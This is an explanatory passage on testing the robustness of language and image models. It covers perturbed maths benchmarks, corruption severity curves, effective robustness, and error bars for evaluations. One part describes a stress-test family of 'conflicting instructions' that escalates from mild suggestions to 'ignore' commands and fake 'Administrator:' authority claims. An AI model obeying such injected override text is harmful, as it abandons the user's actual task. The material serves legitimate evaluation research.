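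To estimate how much this mattered, the critics measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with more realistic ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's entire 5.9-point drop from the originals to GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B the difference was only 0.8 points. However, these figures come from one template, and the others may have better ranges.

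Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges because they needed enough valid combinations to fill 50 versions. They replied that arithmetic at this level was too easy for mistakes in it to explain the results. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a four-step problem, that difference would lower the chance of getting every step right by about 2.3 points, from 95.7% to 93.4%, but the model's score fell by 7.9 points.

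Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are indeed larger overall than in the originals, but that this matters only for some models. Larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma2-9B, which fits the reply. For other models, including Microsoft's Phi-2, they accounted for much of the drop in performance. When the researchers had Phi-2 write a short program for each question and let a computer do the arithmetic, the model no longer did significantly worse on the altered versions.

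### Were the drops just chance?

A score based on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model gets 88 right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, so its true accuracy could easily be six points higher or lower. Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop is within that margin. Averaging over 5,000 altered questions does not help, because they are still compared with only 100 originals.

The ICLR Blogposts analysis tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are doubtful because someone may have copied a score into the wrong row. The basic and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7B have published GSM-Symbolic scores that are identical to the decimal, as do the two versions of Llama 3 8B, yet on the original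 problems the versions differ by 17 and 13 points respectively. Across all the models together, there was weak evidence of a tendency to score lower on the altered questions.

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the models again and used a more sensitive method, which compares each problem with its own variants. They estimated the probability p of a right answer from this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + b₂γ + u

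Here V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, γ is the measure of number size, and u is the difficulty of the particular template. If b₁ is clearly different from zero, the alteration has an effect that template difficulty and number size do not explain. Without γ in the equation, eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. Adding γ removed the significance for four of them. With 20 models and the usual 5% threshold, about one should appear significant by chance. For five of the eight, the effect also stopped being significant when the researchers rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in any of four ways.

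A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. A test with only 100 originals will miss many drops of three or four points, so the criticism removes much of the evidence for a general decline but doesn't show that there was none.

In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so they ask whether a model that solved the original also solves the renamed versions. Gemma2-9B did not always solve them. This comparison is a contrastive evaluation, and because the numbers are unchanged, harder arithmetic cannot explain the failures. This is the better argument for fragility, but it supports a narrower claim than a general fall in accuracy.

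### Was the extra clause really irrelevant?

Neither objection can explain the results of the irrelevant-clause experiment. The drops were far larger than any plausible effect of bigger numbers, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found them significant for every model. The dispute here is about what the added clause means. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model may reasonably assume that a questioner who mentions five small kiwis wants them left out.

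*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with the extra clauses, so the new study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar ones, which produced 945 usable questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classed each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classed only 117 as irrelevant, even though Claude had been told to write unambiguous clauses. One that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", in a problem about numbers of children. One that failed was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score.

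On the full set, the models' accuracy dropped by nearly as much as in the original study. On the 117 screened questions, the drops for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because the study used the version that was current in 2024. Later improvements to the model cannot explain why its drop disappeared, so the difference must come from the questions.

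But the screening may have removed too much. GPT-5.5 decided which clauses were irrelevant, and if language models share a tendency to treat stray details as important, it would have thrown out exactly the questions that exposed that tendency. One rejected clause was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which many people would ignore. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude kept. Human judges would give a firmer answer about whether the screening was too strict.

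Some of the original failures are also hard to blame on ambiguity. In one question, Liam buys supplies at prices the text describes as current, and the model must work out how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the original drop, perhaps most of it for strong models, but not every error.

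Another study suggests that weaker models do have trouble with irrelevant material. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests, each checked automatically. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled distracting sentences and padding well, but OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini did not. The stronger models also handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well.

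Automatic checks screened the language model's rewrites. For most kinds of change, a language model had to confirm that the new text still implied the old one, and the original numbers had to be intact. These checks would not have caught the toy problem with the neighbour, because adding a sentence leaves all the original statements in place. Golsefid therefore added a separate check that any inserted material was irrelevant or inessential. The study also measured how much each text had changed and labelled it accordingly, because a language model asked for a large change may make only a small one.

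The plain version of GSM-Symbolic is now too easy to be very informative about leading models. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on it in 2024, which left only about five points for improvement. Harder source problems leave more room, and they can also be altered in a way that reveals more.

### Changes that break the method

Every version of the toy problem with new numbers is solved by subtracting three numbers from the total, so a network would pass whether it had memorised this procedure or worked it out. To distinguish the two, the tester needs a question that looks almost the same but requires a different procedure.

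In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) produced two versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. The original method still solves the simple version, but a small edit makes it fail on the hard one. Both versions have new answers, so a model that recites the original answer gets both wrong. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds made the edits.

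In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to one another. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of three people. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and that person's two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the probability is 1/36. In some attempts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively", then followed the old solution to 1/12.

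The simple versions serve as a control. If a model fails both the simple and the hard versions, unfamiliar wording or numbers may be the cause. If it fails only the hard ones, it can apply the method but may not notice when the method no longer works. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models, the newest from early 2025, did much worse on the hard versions than on the originals.

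The control also revealed a more basic kind of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did better on problems from MATH's training set than on those from its test set only when the problems were in their exact original form. It solved 32.3% of the original training problems and 5.2% of the original test problems, but 7.3% and 7.8% after simple edits.

The weakness of the design, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the hard versions are more difficult than the original problems. They often involve more complicated mathematical objects or more general cases. The 16-point drop for o1-mini therefore combines two effects: some problems were too hard for it, and on others it wrongly applied a familiar method. Separating these effects by scores alone would require a third set of problems that were just as hard but unlike anything the model had seen.

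Huang and colleagues instead inspected 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard versions of problems that the model had solved in their original or simple form. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to a memorised method or assumption. The samples are small, and deciding what caused a mistake takes judgement.

In another experiment, which gives more direct evidence, the team showed the models the original problem with its solution before asking the altered question. This helped nearly all of them on the simple versions, where copying the method works. On the hard versions, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also caused many new ones. Most models gained less than five points overall. A lack of mathematical skill alone does not explain why seeing a correct solution to a similar problem would make a model miss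 questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Checking the items before running the test

The easiest check is to solve the altered question with a program, so it should come first. The program should preferably use a different method from the one used to build the question, since reusing a faulty formula would repeat its error. For the seating problem, a program can list all 720 orders and count the 20 that qualify. Huang and colleagues barred the models from using code because brute-force searches solved many of the problems trivially, and the same searches could verify an answer key.

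For pictures, a simulator can supply the correct answer. Rim, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-IQ*, generated about 80,000 scenes of stacked identical objects and asked models to count the objects, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the visible ones. The simulator records the correct answer to this question and to nine simpler ones, such as the number of columns. But a correctly recorded label may still not measure what its name suggests. The "hidden object count" task asks for the number of visible objects directly above a hidden one. In 17.9% of views, this is less than the number of hidden objects, because some hidden objects are stacked on each other.

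Independent review comes second, because a program cannot judge whether the wording is ambiguous. Reviewers should solve the question without seeing the answer key. In MATH-Perturb, a second annotator checked every answer, and the team then re-examined each question on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. Checking disagreements finds faults efficiently, but it misses questions where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. It also tends to raise the model's score, since reviewers correct or remove only questions that the model appeared to fail.

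The last check is to run some very easy questions through the full test, with the same instructions, worked examples and scoring program. These could include "There are 2 blocks and 1 ball. How many toys are there?" for the toy problem, or a single box on an empty floor for stacked objects. If a capable model gets these wrong, the tester should suspect the prompt or the scoring before the model. Both GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluations could take the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that wrote "There are 3 toys, counting the 2 blocks" could score zero. The tester has to choose questions that are easy for networks, which are not always the ones people find easy, and repeat the check for every prompt format. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples, Llama 3 8B gave many empty answers to problems it had attempted under the original prompt.

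## Measuring how performance falls as conditions get harder

Once the altered inputs have passed these checks, the tester has to decide how strong the alteration should be. A drop in accuracy measured at only one strength depends heavily on that choice. Suppose two image networks are tested at five levels of fog. As the fog thickens, network A gets 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the images right, and network B gets 89%, 88%, 87%, 76% and 10%. Both average 70%, but a tester who used only the third level would find B 17 points better, and one who used only the fifth would find A 40 points better.

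A curve of accuracy against severity, the measured size of the change, shows how each network's performance falls. Network A's accuracy declines steadily as fog thickens, so its users get some warning before it becomes useless. Network B works almost normally up to a certain thickness of fog and then fails nearly completely. B is dangerous for a camera that might be used in thick fog, but is the better choice otherwise.

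### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It uses held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 categories that is commonly used to train and compare image networks. Each photograph has 75 damaged versions, covering 15 types of corruption at five severities. Some of the variation within a severity is random, so the pattern of fog, for example, differs between photographs. Developers should not train networks on these corruptions, but they can use four additional types to adjust a network before the test.

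Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The corruption error of network f on corruption c is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where E is the error rate at severity s and both sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors allows for the fact that fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged photographs, so it compares how much the two networks deteriorate.

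Suppose the reference network is wrong on 44% of clear photographs and on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at five increasing levels of fog. A newer network is wrong on 24% of the clear ones, then on 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Its corruption error is 280/350, or 80%. Its relative corruption error is (280 − 5 × 24) / (350 − 5 × 44) = 160/130, or 123%. The newer network makes a fifth fewer errors in fog, but it loses more accuracy between clear and foggy photographs than the reference does.

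The real results followed this pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged photographs, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, so most of its advantage on damaged photographs came from being more accurate in general. The advantage also varied with the type of damage.

| Group | ResNet-50's corruption error (AlexNet = 100) |
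|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic stretching 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

Some other designs improved robustness itself. DenseNet-121 had an error rate of 25.6% on clear photographs, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was only 73.4% and its relative mCE 92.8%. The much larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

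Both formulas add up the five severities, so networks A and B in the fog example would get the same corruption error. The mCE is convenient for ranking networks, but a tester needs the 75 separate error rates to see how a network fails. Even those rates can change when engineers retrain the same network.

### Fragile or just weaker

Subtracting the clean error rate can also mislead. A network that guesses at random is no less accurate when the photographs get worse, so it would look perfectly robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how accurate a network with a given standard accuracy usually is under the shift.

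They tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including several collections of unaltered photographs gathered in new ways. One was ImageNetV2, a fresh attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set. All 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training did worse on it than on the original, but their original accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly. A line β fitted to these 78 networks, on a logarithmic scale, gives the expected accuracy under the shift. A network's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

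ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues describe one network that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second. Their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points, so the second network is specifically fragile to the shift, even though it classifies more of the shifted photographs correctly. A third network might fall from 70% to 57%, exactly as the line predicts. It has the lowest accuracy of the three under the shift, but only because it is a weaker network in general.

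A network can have high effective robustness and still not be useful, because it can rise above the line by getting worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), which is the change in accuracy under the shift when a network f is modified to f′. They tested networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to cause errors. These networks were 6.7 points above the line on average on a test that scores networks on their worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

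In the same study, robustness to computed changes such as noise and blur was at best weakly related to robustness on the newly gathered photographs, so a good ImageNet-C result is limited evidence of the latter. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the clearest examples were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

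Effective robustness depends on the networks used to draw the line, because a different group could give a different prediction. A tester with only one network can plot its curve but cannot tell from it whether the decline is unusual for a network of that accuracy.

### Turning a familiar object

A three-dimensional computer model of an object lets a tester change one physical property at a time and measure the change in degrees or pixels, whereas fog changes contrast, colour and outlines together. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used such models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, drawn on a plain background. It mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google network with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet. The network recognised the drawn objects in ordinary views 83.23% of the time, so its failures in other views can't be blamed on the drawings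 themselves.

When the team chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random, the network classified only 3.09% of images correctly for the median object. This figure reflects distance as well as rotation, because the random distances made many objects small and most of the network's correct answers came when the object was near the camera.

To separate the causes, Alcorn and colleagues ran a second experiment. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had recognised and changed one property at a time to 100 random values.

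| Property changed | Typical failure rate | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Tipping forward or back (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column gives the nearest failure among 100 random values, so it does not mean that the network failed at every larger angle. As an object turned, the network alternated between recognising it and failing to. Accuracy can fall, recover and fall again as the angle increases, so a tester who tries only a few angles may miss those at which the network fails.

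Training on unusual poses did little to help AlexNet recognise new objects. Retraining it on such poses of 30 objects cut its error rate on random poses of those same objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from familiar categories, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

Later networks do better, though unevenly. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% from upright to unusual orientations. It fell by 14.5% for the best network, which had been trained on a very large dataset. Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, included vision-language models (language models that also accept images). GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were still brittle, while Gemini 1.5 performed very well.

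### Shifting an image by one pixel

A one-pixel shift is about the smallest change of position a tester can make, and nobody would notice it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed.

The result depended on how the team shifted the image. One method cut a square out of a larger photograph, then cut another square one pixel away. Another shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The team tested two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries. Their classifications changed for 6.1% and 14% of photographs with the first method, and for 20% and 29% with the second. The second method keeps the whole photograph, but the black background looks unlike most training images,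 so the higher figures reflect both sensitivity to position and the unfamiliar layout.

These results are surprising because the networks apply the same feature detectors across the whole image, which ought to make position irrelevant. Azulay and Weiss trace much of the problem to a step that saves computation by keeping only some of the detectors' responses, such as every second one. If a detector responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, the network keeps the response only when the wheel is on an even-numbered pixel.

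In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test with newer networks and larger shifts. They moved the frame within a larger photograph, as if the camera had turned very slightly. DINOv2 and open-CLIP, both trained on very large collections of images, kept the same label in the following percentages of cases.

| Network and choice of shift | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
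|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, random shift | 97.60 | 96.66 | 96.21 | 95.87 |
| DINOv2, worst shift allowed | 93.45 | 88.50 | 86.26 | 84.16 |
| open-CLIP, random shift | 94.44 | 92.53 | 91.47 | 90.54 |
| open-CLIP, worst shift allowed | 85.37 | 74.55 | 69.40 | 65.25 |

When shifts are random, more than half of the performance drop occurs at one pixel, and increasing the shift to nine pixels adds little. The worst-case curve is much steeper, partly because a larger maximum shift gives the tester more shifts to choose from. Researchers should therefore state whether each point on a severity curve is an average or a worst case.

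### Where image models stand now

ImageNet-C has become a weaker test of unfamiliar conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections taken from the web contain plenty of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images had similar damage. A good score is still useful to someone who needs a network to work in fog, but it is weak evidence of how the network would handle kinds of damage absent from its training. Scores keep improving, and among the recent networks compared in *DINOv3* (2025) they range from 40.0 for the worst to 19.6 for DINOv3 itself, where lower is better.

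LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, again at five levels. The task is to place each image in one of 16 broad categories, so guessing would give about 6% accuracy. Li and colleagues chose the levels so that the performance of either human participants or a standard network ranged from nearly perfect to chance. A failure at the hardest levels might therefore only mean that the distortion had removed the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, the team retrained a large network on other photographs with the same distortions.

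| Distortion | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small similar-coloured pictures replace each part of the image (mosaic) | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Curved vertical line segments replace the image | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Horizontal strips and colours shift sideways (glitch) | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Light and dark squares alternate | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes cover the object | 64.4 | 89.8 |
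| Patches of other images cover the object (stickers) | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| No distortion | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The retrained network's scores show that most of the images still contained enough information to classify them, though the network may have learned to use the background rather than the object. Across the 58 networks tested, scores varied far more than on ImageNet-C, and the best matched or beat the best human participants.

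Vision-language models have different weak points. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on 42 types of image change at three severities, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the picture upside down. On MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered the nine main models' scores by only 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Some changes that stretched or resampled the picture lowered scores by up to 34 points. The team ordered the severities of each change by how bad the pictures looked, which was a poor guide to how hard different changes were for the models.

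Turning pictures upside down reduced performance more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest severity. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because inverting a picture changes the right answer to a question about which object is on top.

These models can answer many questions from the text alone, which limits how far damage to the picture can lower their scores. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with the picture minus its accuracy without one. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with a visual gain of 48.2 points, and its worst drop was 30.2 points, or 63% of the gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of specialist questions, its worst drop was only 9.0 points, but this was 79% of its visual gain of 11.4 points.

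*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) varied an object's size, position and orientation. Accuracy fell sharply as the object shrank, then levelled off once it filled about 1% of the image. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 corruptions at five severities and recorded the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer. A model could keep its answer while its support for that answer weakened, a change that accuracy does not measure. Accuracy could even rise when wrong answers changed to right ones, though these changes were unstable.

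### Severity for language models

Rewording and distraction have no natural scale, unlike blur. Golsefid built a scale for the 4,473 tests derived from the GSM-Symbolic problems, dividing them into seven families with five levels each. Six families leave the right answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse to answer or point out the flaw.

For five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text has changed:

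score = 1 − 2M/T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. If the tester adds a 100-character sentence to a 200-character problem, M is 200 and T is 500, so the score is 0.2. The measured score determined each text's level, regardless of the level requested. Each family has its own cut-offs between levels. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, from mild suggestions ("perhaps") through open commands ("ignore") to false claims of authority ("Administrator:"). The levels of unanswerable questions are simply five different types. Of 5,673 candidate texts, 78.9% passed the automatic checks.

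Golsefid summarises the results with two measures besides accuracy. Stability gives more weight to answers on heavily altered texts:

Stability = Σ(correctᵢ × scoreᵢ) / Σ scoreᵢ

If a model is right on two texts with scores of 0.1 and wrong on one with a score of 0.6, its accuracy is 67% but its Stability is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The Collapse Point is the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems:

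Collapse Point = min{k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)}

With a baseline of 0.95, the threshold is 0.76. If accuracy at the five levels is 0.94, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.60, the Collapse Point is level 4.

The study tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. The table gives each model's Stability, with its Collapse Point in brackets if it had one.

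| Family (number of tests) | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the unaltered problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Rewording (573) | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors and other noise (751) | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Layout (818) | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences (605) | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
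| Padding (737) | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions (600) | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable questions (389) | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The four models had different weaknesses. GPT-4o mini withstood every level of rewording but collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini handled irrelevant sentences but collapsed on typing errors. All four collapsed under conflicting instructions, although o4-mini and Gemini collapsed only at the most extreme level.

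Unanswerable questions gave the most uneven results. When essential information was missing, the models recognised this in 92% to 95% of cases, and when evidence was invented, they recognised it in 78% to 90%. They did worse on facts nobody could know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). When the question had an impossible premise, the three larger models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, objected 47% of the time. The prompt asked every model for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged refusals. GPT-4o mini graded the responses to these questions, including its own.

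Combining all seven families into one curve is misleading. Overall accuracy declines gently up to level 4, then drops at level 5, to 0.65 for o4-mini and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the other models. Much of that drop comes from questions with impossible premises, which are the fifth type of unanswerable question in Golsefid's list. If they had been listed first, the steep fall would have come at level 1.

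### The threshold and the scale

The 80% threshold is a convention, and Golsefid describes it only as marking moderate failure. In the worked example, the Collapse Point would be level 3 with a 90% threshold (0.855) and level 5 with a 70% threshold, and there would be no collapse with a 60% threshold. Because the accuracies are the same in all three cases, a Collapse Point is hard to interpret without them.

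Chance can also move it. The 605 tests with irrelevant sentences average about 121 per level. At a true accuracy of 0.76, a score based on 121 tests has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 121), or about 3.9 percentage points. The example's 0.74 is only two points below the threshold, so a second set of questions could easily give a score above it. The uncertainty may be greater still, because many of the tests are variants of the same problem.

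Setting the threshold relative to each model's own baseline stops a weak model from counting as collapsed at the start of the test. But o4-mini then counts as collapsed once its score falls below 0.784, and Phi-4-mini only below 0.578. A model can therefore have a later Collapse Point than another and still get fewer questions right at every level. Comparison with the baseline makes least sense for unanswerable questions, because it compares a model's refusal rate with its accuracy in arithmetic.

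The proportion of changed characters may not measure difficulty well. Two added sentences of the same length get almost the same score, even if one describes the weather and the other gives a tempting but irrelevant number. Inserting "not" barely changes the score but can reverse the meaning of a problem. The measure also affects Stability for conflicting instructions, where a long, mild suggestion carries more weight than a short, forceful command. But anyone can repeat the character count and get the same result. The measure supports statements such as "accuracy fell when padding made up half of the text", but not the claim that level 3 padding is as hard as level 3 rewording.

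The severities in ImageNet-C and *VLM-RobustBench* have the same limitation, as the frosted-glass result shows. Degrees of rotation and pixels of movement at least have a fixed physical meaning, though eight degrees of pitch may not be as hard as eight degrees of yaw. A tester could instead define severity by performance, as Li and colleagues partly did when they set their hardest levels at the point where people or a standard network were guessing. Levels chosen this way are easier to compare across distortions. But the reference network's curve then falls by design, so only other networks' curves provide new information.

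## Repeating runs and retraining to see whether a result is stable

An accuracy score would change if the tester used new questions. It could also change with the same questions, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If engineers retrained the network in exactly the same way, they would get a slightly different network, whose score could also differ. Before explaining a drop in accuracy, a tester needs to know how much scores change for these reasons alone.

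| What varies | How to measure the variation | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the tester drew | Compare scores across questions, or test on a new set | How another training run would have turned out |
| Which answer the model happened to sample | Ask the same questions several times | How the model would do on other questions |
| Which network the training run produced | Train several times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training) | How networks from a different training method behave |

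### New questions and repeated answers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n questions, then measures how much the score would vary from one draw to another. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. For one of Anthropic's models, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, but the correct figure was 1.34.

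The correction is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions that belong together:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counted in both orders. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of each of 100 problems, and a model gets 80% of the 1,000 questions right. If the results on all the questions were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points. If the model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the test would give only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.0 points. Tests built from templates fall between these two cases, so they need the correction.

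When a tester compares two scores on the same questions, a paired calculation, which uses the change on each question, can detect smaller differences. In the farm network example, moving 1,000 animals from meadows to beaches turned 45 right answers into wrong ones and 25 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy fell from 95% to 93%. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of photographs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.06 points, and a two-point drop could be chance. Because the photographs are matched, the tester can use the paired calculation, which gives a standard error of √((0.070 − 0.02²)/1000), or 0.83 points. The drop is then 2.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

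Asking each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty. The variance of a model's score on a question is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Averaging K answers to each question divides the variance between answers by K, so two answers cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions still differ in difficulty. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, for the same reason, the spread of scores over repeated runs is a sufficient error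 bar only if the tester cares about no other questions.

Better data analysis can detect smaller differences between models. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With an unpaired comparison, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

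Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to stop the answers from varying. In the example above, if the questions are true-or-false, a model at zero temperature would always be right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance between questions would triple to 1/4, equal to the previous total, and repeated answers could no longer reduce the total. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, so the tester would be measuring a different behaviour.

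### Fifty copies of one image network

Asking a network new questions, or the same questions again, cannot show whether another training run would have produced a network with the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks with about the same accuracy on the standard test but different behaviour elsewhere.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a simple model of an epidemic to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. With β = 0.5 and D = 5, the growth rate is 0.3 per day. It is also 0.3 with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early case counts equally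 well, but at the peak 23% of the population is infected at once in the first and 40% in the second. An algorithm that fits β and D to the early data will settle on one pair or another depending on where it starts. A deep network has vastly more parameters, so its training data may leave far more undetermined.

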